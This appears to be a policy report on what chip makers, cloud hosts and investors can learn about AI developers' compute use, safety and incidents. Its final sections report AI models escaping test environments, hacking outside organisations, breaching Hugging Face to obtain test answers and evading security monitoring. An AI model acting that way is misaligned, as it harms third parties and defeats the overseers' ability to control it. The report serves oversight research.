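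When chips are scarce, a chip maker can also get information by making preferred access conditional on monitoring. Nvidia gives its official cloud partners preferred access to chips, and by early November 2026 it was requiring Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become partners to enrol in its monitoring software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It had also reportedly removed half the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers to reserve at least 51 per cent of their computing services for customers outside China. The prospect of preferred access works on companies that expect to need more chips, but a smuggler who already has enough can ignore it.

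### Drivers and fleet-management software

An Nvidia chip needs a driver, the program that lets the operating system control it. Nvidia also supplies Data Center GPU Manager, a free tool that takes the load, power and temperature readings described earlier. Both run on the customer's machines. TechSpot describes the manager as a tool for local, low-level diagnostics that gives no central view of a company's chips. Engineers in the data centre can read its output without sending it to Nvidia.

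In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that sends measurements from customers' machines to a service Nvidia hosts. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each machine. Nvidia said the agent would report power spikes, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the health of the links between chips, hot spots, software settings and errors. It said that the service was optional, that the agent could read data but not change anything, and that Nvidia would publish the agent's code. It also said that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

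Nvidia released the product, Fleet Intelligence, for general use in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. The published version also uses attestation, daily or on demand, to check each chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip. Nvidia supports this check only on its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but Nvidia learns nothing from it about the model the chip is running.

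The telemetry could reveal more, because it includes load, memory activity and power, the kinds of readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognise training. Nvidia could try the same with customers that enrol, if the readings arrive often enough. Nvidia presents the service as a way to find failing parts and idle machines, and has not announced any plan to classify customers' jobs.

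Fleet Intelligence can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites a Reuters report. That usually identifies the country but not the building. The software is optional, so smugglers can decline to install it, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out at the launch.

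On 30 November 2026, the day before chief executive Jensen Huang's first appearance in Congress, Nvidia said it would require certain non-US neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. It also promised to check sites after delivery. The tool then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Colossus 1 data centre alone has about twice as many. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for companies that fail to comply.

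The new rule is aimed at smuggling and doesn't cover the US data centres where Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work. Nvidia gets telemetry from those sites only if the owner, the operator or the developer chooses to send it.

### Location checks on exported chips

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would have required high-performance AI chips to include "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. A House committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

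That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's engineers had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. By late November it was advertising its own tracking tool, which weakened the objection that tracking was infeasible.

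Lawmakers agreed in early December to add the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not passed this one by 4 December. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Depending on how the department writes the rule, Nvidia might be able to satisfy it with software like Fleet Intelligence.

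A stricter method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is roughly 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least about 37 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion can delay the signal from a nearby chip, and the method can't locate a chip that is still in its box, because it sends no reply.

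*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found this method more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners post chips in for checking. It concluded that a central system was affordable and would give inspectors leads, but that its weaknesses had received too little attention. It recommended that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

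Location checks don't require anyone to look at the customer's work, but lawmakers have considered going further. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article opposed to the bill, objects that one version raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". Requiring such methods would let chip makers or the government see some of what only hosts can see now. The article also warns that foreign customers would turn to Chinese chips advertised as free of tracking.

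### Faults and returned parts

Chips in large clusters fail often enough that a chip maker can learn a good deal from the failures. Nvidia's software records memory errors, faults in the links between chips, and numbered error codes from the driver. Fleet Intelligence collects anonymous data about these faults from every machine where customers have installed it, and Nvidia plans to use the data to predict which parts will fail.

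A warranty return also shows which customer had a chip and roughly how long it lasted. A chip maker could check the returned chip against its sales records and notice that it came from a company other than the recorded buyer. But a buyer of smuggled chips has a strong incentive to throw a broken one away instead of returning it. Warranty returns are nearly useless for judging AI safety, because a memory module fails in the same way whether the model running on it is dangerous or harmless.

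### Nvidia's engineers and DeepSeek

A chip maker sees the most of a developer's work when its own engineers help with it. Because they know the chips, they can find where a training run wastes the hardware's speed, then rewrite the most heavily used code or suggest changes to the model that suit the hardware better. To do this, they need to know how the customer has built its model and divided it among the chips, which hosts seldom learn from telemetry.

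In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek startled investors with models that rivalled some of the best American ones but had needed far less computing power. On 28 January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's technology development staff had helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He based this on Nvidia's own records of its activities in 2024, which the committee had obtained. Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for Nvidia's business customers. It described the purpose of the relationship as promoting the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improving its products.

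Moolenaar also quoted an internal Nvidia report that DeepSeek-V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market and sold it there until the US restricted it in 2023. That many hours would keep 2,000 chips busy for 58 days. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier worked example, the run used at most 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the US once required developers to report. A regulator that relied on compute accounting would have had no reason to look at the run.

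The figure is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than the letter suggests, because DeepSeek published the same sentence in the abstract of its technical report in December 2024. The co-design work is better evidence, since engineers who had helped make the training so efficient were better placed than almost anyone else outside DeepSeek to foresee how good a model a Chinese company could build with restricted chips.

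They had much less chance of foreseeing who would use it. Moolenaar accepts in his letter that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time, that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia treated it as a legitimate commercial partner entitled to standard technical support. Evidence of military use came later, from other sources. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, used Chinese procurement records to report that China's armed forces were adopting DeepSeek's models. Other reports said the models were used in military hospitals and in units that plan for defence mobilisation.

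Nvidia responded that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that depending on American technology would make no sense for the Chinese military, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military* (Nellis, 2026). This does not address Moolenaar's point, which was also about a model that Nvidia had helped to train. Huang told House members in December 2026 that he had not known that the Chinese military used Nvidia's chips.

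Moolenaar concluded that if Nvidia could not rule out military use, the government needed strict licensing and enforcement. His case is strongest against policies that rely on a seller's assurances about its customers, and weaker as a criticism of what Nvidia's engineers noticed. DeepSeek released its models as free downloads, so an army hospital could use one without dealing with DeepSeek, and even an engineer working in DeepSeek's offices might have seen no sign of it. Working closely with a developer can give a chip maker early warning that the developer is about to build a more capable model. But Nvidia had a commercial reason to welcome such a model, and no public rule required it to report one that fell so far below the threshold.

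### Companies that design the chips and host them

A developer that wants a future chip to suit its models has to tell the designer what it expects those models to need, perhaps years before the chip exists. The Federal Trade Commission found that the terms of some partnerships between cloud companies and developers included collaboration on chip design. Such plans stay relevant for longer than a chip maker's telemetry, but they concern models that nobody has trained yet.

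Google and Amazon can see more than Nvidia because they design accelerators and also run the data centres that house them. Google knows how many TPUs it has made available to Anthropic, where they are and how much power they draw, without asking Anthropic to install anything. According to the US think tank CNAS (2024), Google also remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips running in its data centres.

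A company that both designs and hosts the chips can also account for compute more easily, because it can better estimate utilisation, the hardest figure for a host to estimate. It knows what each internal counter measures and how fast the chip can run a given kind of calculation, and its engineers may have helped the customer tune the job. It could also compare the meter readings with test runs on identical machines. Amazon will be able to do this for two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

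Google could see less of this as Anthropic leases chips and puts them in data centres that other companies operate. Google knows about as much about a TPU in a building it doesn't run as Nvidia knows about a GPU it has sold. Nvidia also hosts chips on a smaller scale, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its DGX Cloud service.

### What a chip maker could vouch for

Sales records, signed identities and timed replies could together help show that a particular company has, say, 50,000 working H100s within 1,000 kilometres of a given landmark. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a benefit for chip owners, who could prove that they had not passed chips to restricted buyers. A regulator could use the number of chips to calculate the company's maximum computing power and compare it with what its hosts report.

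A chip maker could vouch for the software as well only if the customer agreed to attestation of the job itself and an inspector knew which program the fingerprint belonged to. The number and location of the chips don't reveal how many models they are training, what data they are using, or whether a finished model can write malware or deceive its users. DeepSeek's H800s could have passed every check of type, number and location, because Nvidia had sold that chip legally in China, but those checks would not have shown how good DeepSeek-V3 would be.

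## What suppliers learn as investors, engineering partners and resellers

A supplier that owns part of a developer, works on its products or sells its models also learns about the developer through contracts and people. It may receive weekly revenue figures, hear about important decisions in advance, or have its own engineers on the developer's teams. The terms of these arrangements are mostly private, and the public knows about them mainly from a US government study published in January 2025 and the documents Anthropic filed to sell its shares.

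### The FTC's orders to five companies

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the agency's technology staff, draws on information the companies supplied until September 2024 and public reports up to January 2025. The staff wrote it in their own name, not the Commission's, and did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally.

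In its orders, the FTC asked for each partnership's contracts and side letters, the reasons for the deal, any board seats, and the dates, subjects and attendees of the partners' regular meetings. It also asked about exclusive or privileged access to products. None of the questions was about model safety. The FTC was studying competition, so it could easily have missed safety information that passed between the companies.

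To protect trade secrets, the staff combined some answers and blacked out names, figures and whole sentences. In many of their findings, they therefore report only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. Readers usually can't tell which one, and they can't tell whether two of these findings are about the same partnership, so it's possible that no single cloud company has all of these rights over its partner.

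Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, welcomed the study for describing the partnerships in more detail than anyone had published before. But she dissented from the chapter on their possible effects, which discusses access to computing power and talent, the cost of changing hosts, and what cloud companies might do with sensitive information. Her statement refers to concerns that Ferguson set out separately, and doesn't dispute any particular fact about the contracts. She suggested that a future study might examine whether agreements between these companies restrict free speech.

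### Consultation, advance notice and conditions on money

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The FTC noted that some companies had used these rights more than others. The contract determines which decisions count as important. A merger or a new investor almost certainly would, but releasing a model after a worrying test result might not.

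Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that registered its shares for sale, describes the holders of its nonvoting stock as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon and Google are therefore unlikely to learn much about Anthropic's plans through shareholder votes, and have to rely on their contracts and on the people who work with Anthropic every day.

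Anthropic published many of those contracts with its prospectus in October 2026, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. US securities rules let a company leave out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning they would not matter much to an investor. The missing terms include the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets that some of Google's money depends on, and the units of capacity that some of Amazon's depends on.

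Conditions like these give an investor a reason to ask for data. Google can't know whether Anthropic has reached a revenue target without seeing its revenue. Amazon releases its promised financing in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches computing capacity targets, and it can measure some of that capacity itself because it hosts Anthropic. The conditions that Rijo and NDTV Profit describe concern revenue and capacity, but a financing agreement could in principle also make money depend on safety tests, which would give the investor a reason to ask for the results.

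### Models, training methods and engineers

More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, which can include models, training methods and source code, and sometimes the right to test or sell it. The FTC also found documents about direct access to the specifications of the newest models, and to the developers' methods for building, testing and deploying them. As an example of a specification, the staff cite OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights", which concern the first round of training, among the things the partners might share.

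The cloud companies wanted this knowledge partly because they were building models of their own. One called its partnership a "bridge" that would let it learn about frontier models until its own could compete. Another wrote that waiting for its own models to mature risked missing the chance to develop the technology it would need to build and run AI applications. Executives at one company, however, agreed that it made no sense to pay for a partner's models and also develop their own. One respondent described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. A developer that worries about this has a reason to share as little as its contract allows, even when the information would also help someone check its safety.

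Documents can't convey everything about how to train a model, so the partners also exchanged staff. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to join teams at the other, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. A respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology. According to one document, a company wanted senior engineers and data scientists to speed up inference, improve fine-tuning, help with training and research new model designs. Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek similar help, but in these partnerships the engineers' employer could also be the developer's investor and competitor.

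Suppliers also learn from less formal contact. Developers met their cloud partners regularly to solve technical problems that were holding them up. They also met to discuss products, and sometimes to give updates on a developer's performance and finances.

Cloud companies have also hired the chief executives of smaller developers. In 2024, Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft AI, Character.AI's returned to Google to help lead work on its Gemini models, and Adept's took over one of Amazon's AI units. The FTC raised the concern that these moves might concentrate rare skills in a few companies. They also bring knowledge into a supplier, such as which experiments failed at the executive's former laboratory. That knowledge soon becomes outdated, though, because the new employer gets no updates from the laboratory.

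### Model outputs and plans for future chips

At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote that the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it understand the value of high-quality training data. A smaller or weaker model can improve a great deal by imitating a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Another cloud company was interested in getting its partner's data directly. At least one developer also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products.

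The partners also planned chips together. Anthropic worked with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design business, on future versions of Trainium. OpenAI helped Microsoft refine a chip called Maia and tested it with its own models. One participant estimated that such work had given the cloud company more computing for its money. At least one cloud company also wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

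One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure" and expected this to give it an advantage in chips, networks, software and data centres. A host can use the same knowledge to decide where to build and how much power to order.

### Revenue and customers

Public reports say that all three partnerships included revenue sharing, in some cases covering what the developer earned by selling access to its models directly. A cloud company that is due a share of a developer's revenue needs a way to check the total, which helps explain why it would see detailed sales figures. The FTC found that at least one cloud company could see how many customers used its partner's direct service, and that it also looked at weekly revenue trends and updates on customers. At least one contract explicitly required the partners to exchange financial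 and performance information, which one respondent called "very sensitive".

A cloud company that competes with a developer can also use these figures. If it sees the developer's sales to software engineers double in two months, it can move more of its own researchers to coding models before anyone else notices the demand. The FTC raised this possibility but did not show that any company had done it. One cloud company wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

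A cloud company's internal rules determine whether its model builders see the figures. In a blog post accompanying the study, FTC staff said it was an open question how cloud companies share information between their AI development, investment and cloud teams. One company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment in a developer and the developer's commitment to buy cloud services. But the documents suggested that several companies saw the two deals as linked.

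### What a reseller sees

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run model catalogues for their cloud customers, which include their own models, their partners' models and many others. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024. The company that runs a catalogue can see which industries are starting to use AI and which models its customers prefer. At least one cloud company had data comparing the use of its own models with that of other developers' models, and used the data to make business decisions. It can collect such data about any developer in the catalogue, including those in which it has no stake.

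This channel has become much more important to Anthropic since the FTC collected its documents. It now brings in nearly half of the company's revenue, or about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The resellers also bill the customers. At the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to Business Standard. Amazon and Google kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sold through them in 2025. To calculate the bill and their fee, resellers need to know who the customer is and how much it spent.

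Anthropic warns shareholders that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive*. It says this could affect how much computing power they allocate to it and how hard they try to sell its models. It also says they could favour their own models, and that its ties to them have already drawn attention from competition authorities.

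Anthropic's prospectus confirms that the cloud companies can see its prices. It is stronger evidence of this than the FTC's, because Anthropic names the companies and describes its position in 2026. The warning is not evidence that a cloud company has ever used those prices against Anthropic, since a prospectus lists such risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits if things go wrong.

A reseller can also see when a customer buys both Claude and a rival's model through its catalogue, while each developer sees only its own sale. If Anthropic cut off a customer for misuse and the customer soon moved to another model in the same catalogue, the reseller would be well placed to notice.

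### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has been OpenAI's investor, host and reseller, and for several years it had more ways to learn about OpenAI than most suppliers have to learn about their customers. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In 2020 it announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI alone, and in 2023 it said its cloud would run all of OpenAI's research, products and services for other businesses. While Microsoft was the only host, its telemetry could cover nearly everything OpenAI did.

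Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. A director receives plans, budgets and reports of serious problems, but owes each company a duty of confidentiality and can't simply pass one company's secrets to the other.

In November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data. Nadella had good reason to reassure customers and shareholders that week, so he may have overstated how secure Microsoft was. But his claim makes sense only if Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and to much of the research behind them. With those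 rights, Microsoft could learn far more about a model's abilities than it could from measuring electricity use.

Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board. A board observer can usually attend meetings and read the papers but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, when competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, and that stakeholders would meet regularly to share progress and "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". This is one of the few places in the FTC study where a company gives safety as a reason for sharing information with an investor.

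Investors learn less from a stakeholder meeting than from having an observer on the board. An observer hears directors argue about problems and reads the papers management prepares for them, whereas the company chooses what to present at a stakeholder meeting. If OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether a model was ready for release, an observer might hear both sides, while investors at the meeting might hear only the decision.

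The study describes what Microsoft could learn up to the start of 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in 2025 and again in 2026, and OpenAI now also uses other hosts, so Microsoft's own telemetry no longer covers all of OpenAI's work.

### Which channels carry safety information

Companies set up nearly all of these channels to sell products, build models or protect investments. Some of them carry information about safety anyway:

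| Channel | Commercial purpose | What it could show about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Selling them or using them in products | What a model can do and how it behaves, if the company tests it |
| Training methods and specifications | Building the company's own models | How the developer trained the model and what behaviour it wants |
| Engineers on the developer's teams | Faster, cheaper training and inference | Problems that colleagues discuss or that appear in the engineers' work |
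| Advance notice and meetings | Protecting the investment | Major safety decisions, if the developer chooses or has to mention them |
| Model outputs | Training the company's own models | Examples of harmful or deceptive answers, if someone looks for them |
| Use of models in a catalogue | Billing and product strategy | Unusual use, and customers who move between developers |
| Chip plans | Designing chips and data centres | The likely scale of future models |
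| Revenue and prices | Sharing revenue and planning sales | Almost nothing |

Access to the model itself is the most useful for safety, because the cloud company doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of it. At least one partnership in the FTC study required the developer to offer the same models through its partner's cloud as through its own service, so the developer could not release a new model on its own service first. The cloud company would have needed the model by release day, and probably earlier, to install it and check that it worked. Its staff could have used that time to test whether the model would try to deceive its users or help someone write malware.

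But such a contract guarantees only that the model will be on sale. If the cloud company receives the model two days before release, its engineers may have just enough time to get it running. The clause also covers only models that the developer sells. A developer could use a more capable model for its own research for months, and the clause would give the cloud company no right to see it.

Engineers who work alongside the developer's staff may also see unreleased models, and may be the first outsiders to hear about a failed test. Their employer sent them to make training faster, though, and has no particular reason to ask them about anything else. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, are outsiders who join a developer to check safety. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic is willing to accept them, but would adopt other measures to slow frontier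 AI development only if the whole industry did so. Microsoft and OpenAI also share information for safety reasons through their joint safety board.

Cloud companies receive revenue figures more regularly than any other information, but an investor can learn almost nothing about safety from them. A dangerous model can bring in as much money as a harmless one. A sharp fall in sales could follow a safety incident or, equally, a competitor's new release. Even if an incident did cause the fall, it would already have happened by the time the weekly figures showed the drop.

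The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, another document written for investors, disclosed a month-long pause in AI training and security failures involving four models, according to Hindustan Times. A host might have noticed the pause in its telemetry, unless Anthropic used the machines for other work. To learn why training had paused, the host would have had to ask Anthropic or wait for the prospectus.

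## How much of this information helps to judge safety

Suppliers know much more about how much computing a developer does than about the computing's purpose or results. A safety monitor, such as a regulator or outside auditor, needs to know all three. The grades below show how well suppliers' information answers six questions a monitor might ask. "Direct" means the information could answer the question without relying on the developer's word, "partial" means it would narrow down the answer, and "none" means it would hardly help.

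| Question | Host's measurements and billing | Access as investor, partner or reseller | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a large training run under way? | Direct | Partial | Thousands of chips working in step leave a clear pattern in power and traffic; partners may know of plans for new capacity |
| Is the developer keeping to a declared pause? | Partial | None | Each host can check only its own machines; investors and partners hear what the developer tells them |
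| Does a model have dangerous capabilities? | None | Partial | Power and traffic don't depend on what a model can do; a partner that has the model can test it |
| Are the model's weights secure? | Partial | None | A host may notice a very large transfer, but the developer decides who can open the files |
| Is a model acting outside its test environment? | Partial | None | A host can log unusual connections but doesn't know which ones the developer has forbidden |
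| How heavily does the developer use an unreleased model? | Partial | None | A host can estimate the total amount of inference but not which model is running |

The "direct" grade for large runs assumes that most of the run takes place on one host's machines. A chip maker's sales records can put an upper bound on the size of a run, but they don't help with the other five questions. Engineers who join a developer's teams might learn the answer to any of the six questions, but only by chance and usually under a duty of confidentiality, so what they learn is not reflected in the grades.

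A host's measurements don't depend on what a model can do. A chip does about the same arithmetic per token whether the model is writing a poem or a computer virus, and the network carries both as encrypted text. A reseller or partner with a copy of the model can test it, but often only shortly before its release.

Weights are the values of a model's parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To steal a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, a thief has to move a terabyte, as much data as 250 million answers of 4 kilobytes each. On a cluster that only trains models, and so exchanges little with the internet, a transfer of that size ought to stand out. On machines that serve a popular chatbot, a thief could hide it among the ordinary answers by spreading it over several weeks. The host would at best notice a theft in progress, and wouldn't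 know beforehand that the developer had given too many employees access to the files.

Use of unreleased models matters because developers want these models to help build their successors. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this, according to thezvi. A host can estimate a developer's internal inference by subtraction. Suppose its classifier attributes 40 per cent of the developer's chip-hours to inference, and the traffic leaving the data centre accounts for 25 per cent. The other 15 per cent must be work whose output stays inside, such as employees' agents writing code, safety tests, or models practising tasks during reinforcement learning. The host couldn't tell how much of that work involved an unreleased model.

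### What a host could confirm about Anthropic's pause

The pause Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus delayed pre-training, the first round of training, of a new frontier model by more than a month. Anthropic said it wanted to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A developer therefore has a reason to end a pause early, so outsiders have reason to want proof that it hasn't.

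Anthropic delayed a run it had not started, so Google and Amazon wouldn't have seen any machines stop. They would have to show that no run of the right size took place during the pause. Each could look for the largest group of accelerators that worked in step at any time in that period.

Suppose the pause lasted 35 days and Google found no group larger than 10,000 chips. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 34 per cent utilisation, a group of that size could have performed about 10²⁵ operations in that time. If the new model needed at least 10²⁶, Google could rule out that Anthropic had trained it on Google's machines. If Google had found 100,000 chips working in step, which could have reached 10²⁶, it would need to ask Anthropic what the job was.

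Total electricity use would be a poor guide, because Anthropic could have used the new model's chips for other work. That work might have included further training of existing models, which also makes chips work in step. Google could therefore tell how large a job was, but not whether it was for the delayed model or an older one.

Even a clear result from Google would cover only Google's machines. Google and Amazon together account for less than a third of Anthropic's computing commitments. According to thezvi, Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion with two smaller hosts, Nscale and Lambda. SpaceX's Colossus 1 is large enough to have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations during the pause. Commitments are only a rough guide to where Anthropic's chips were during the pause, because they cover many years of spending, but an inspector would still have to ask all these hosts the same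 question.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make a pause easier to verify. A data centre could join each group of, for example, 128 chips with fast links, and give the group only a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text of prompts and answers, but not the far larger stream of updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. The developer could keep serving customers while inspectors checked the wiring without needing to see its code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

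None of these methods would reveal the reason for the pause, which could as easily have been late chips as better safeguards. Google also couldn't judge whether Anthropic's safeguards had improved by the end of the month. It would know about the protection it provides, such as building security, but Anthropic decides which employees and programs can open the weights.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks that models practise on) and suspended certain cybersecurity tests. A host would have almost no chance of confirming either. If Anthropic replaced one set of practice tasks with another, the chips would work in much the same way.

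### Anthropic's tests on live systems

Four cases since 2024 show who has noticed problems like these, and how long it took. In the first, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. There were four such incidents, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

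Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A public software library had automatically removed a harmful file about an hour after one of the models uploaded it, but it was Anthropic that later told the library's operators about the incident.

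The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

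Anthropic needed a complete list of the test machines that had reached the internet, and its first list had gaps. If the company hosting those machines had kept its traffic logs, it could have drawn up a list from them, regardless of how Anthropic and its testing partner believed they had set the machines up. One model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets, the sort of behaviour that a host's security staff might look for.

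But the host could not have known that these machines were supposed to be offline. Most customers want an internet connection, so a host has no reason to find its use suspicious. If Anthropic had told its host that the test machines should never contact the outside world, the host could have raised the alarm at the first connection. Counting chips or measuring power would not have helped, because each run involved a single copy of a model.

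### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model when the models escaped from their isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026).

OpenAI had the earliest warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters reporting cited in Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026).

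Hugging Face was the first to recognise the intrusion as an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several alerts together pointed to a break-in. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials during their own investigation, and when they asked Hugging Face to cancel them, they learned that it already had. By 20 July, the intrusion had been over for a week, and about eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet.

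OpenAI said the models used a substantial amount of inference while looking for a way out. A host might have seen this in the chips' readings, but a difficult test also uses a lot of inference when nothing is wrong.

Another host, Modal, which rents computing power for AI, was closer to the attack. The agents ran code on a Modal customer's service that let anyone on the internet run programs. Modal said that the activity stayed inside the customer's container, a sealed-off space for one customer's software, and that the agents never compromised its platform. Modal was responding to a timeline published by Hugging Face, and its statement did not mention any alert of its own. The agents' programs may not have looked unusual, since the service existed to run strangers' programs.

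Supplier records might have been more useful for investigating what happened inside OpenAI. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An agent with that much access might be able to switch off a developer's monitoring or alter its records. Altering the host's electricity readings and switch logs would be much harder, because they belong to another company and are normally kept outside the customer's account.

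Regulators may not have been entitled to a report. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale, and The Next Web points out that the duty to report begins when a developer puts a model on the market.

### Suspected copying of OpenAI's outputs

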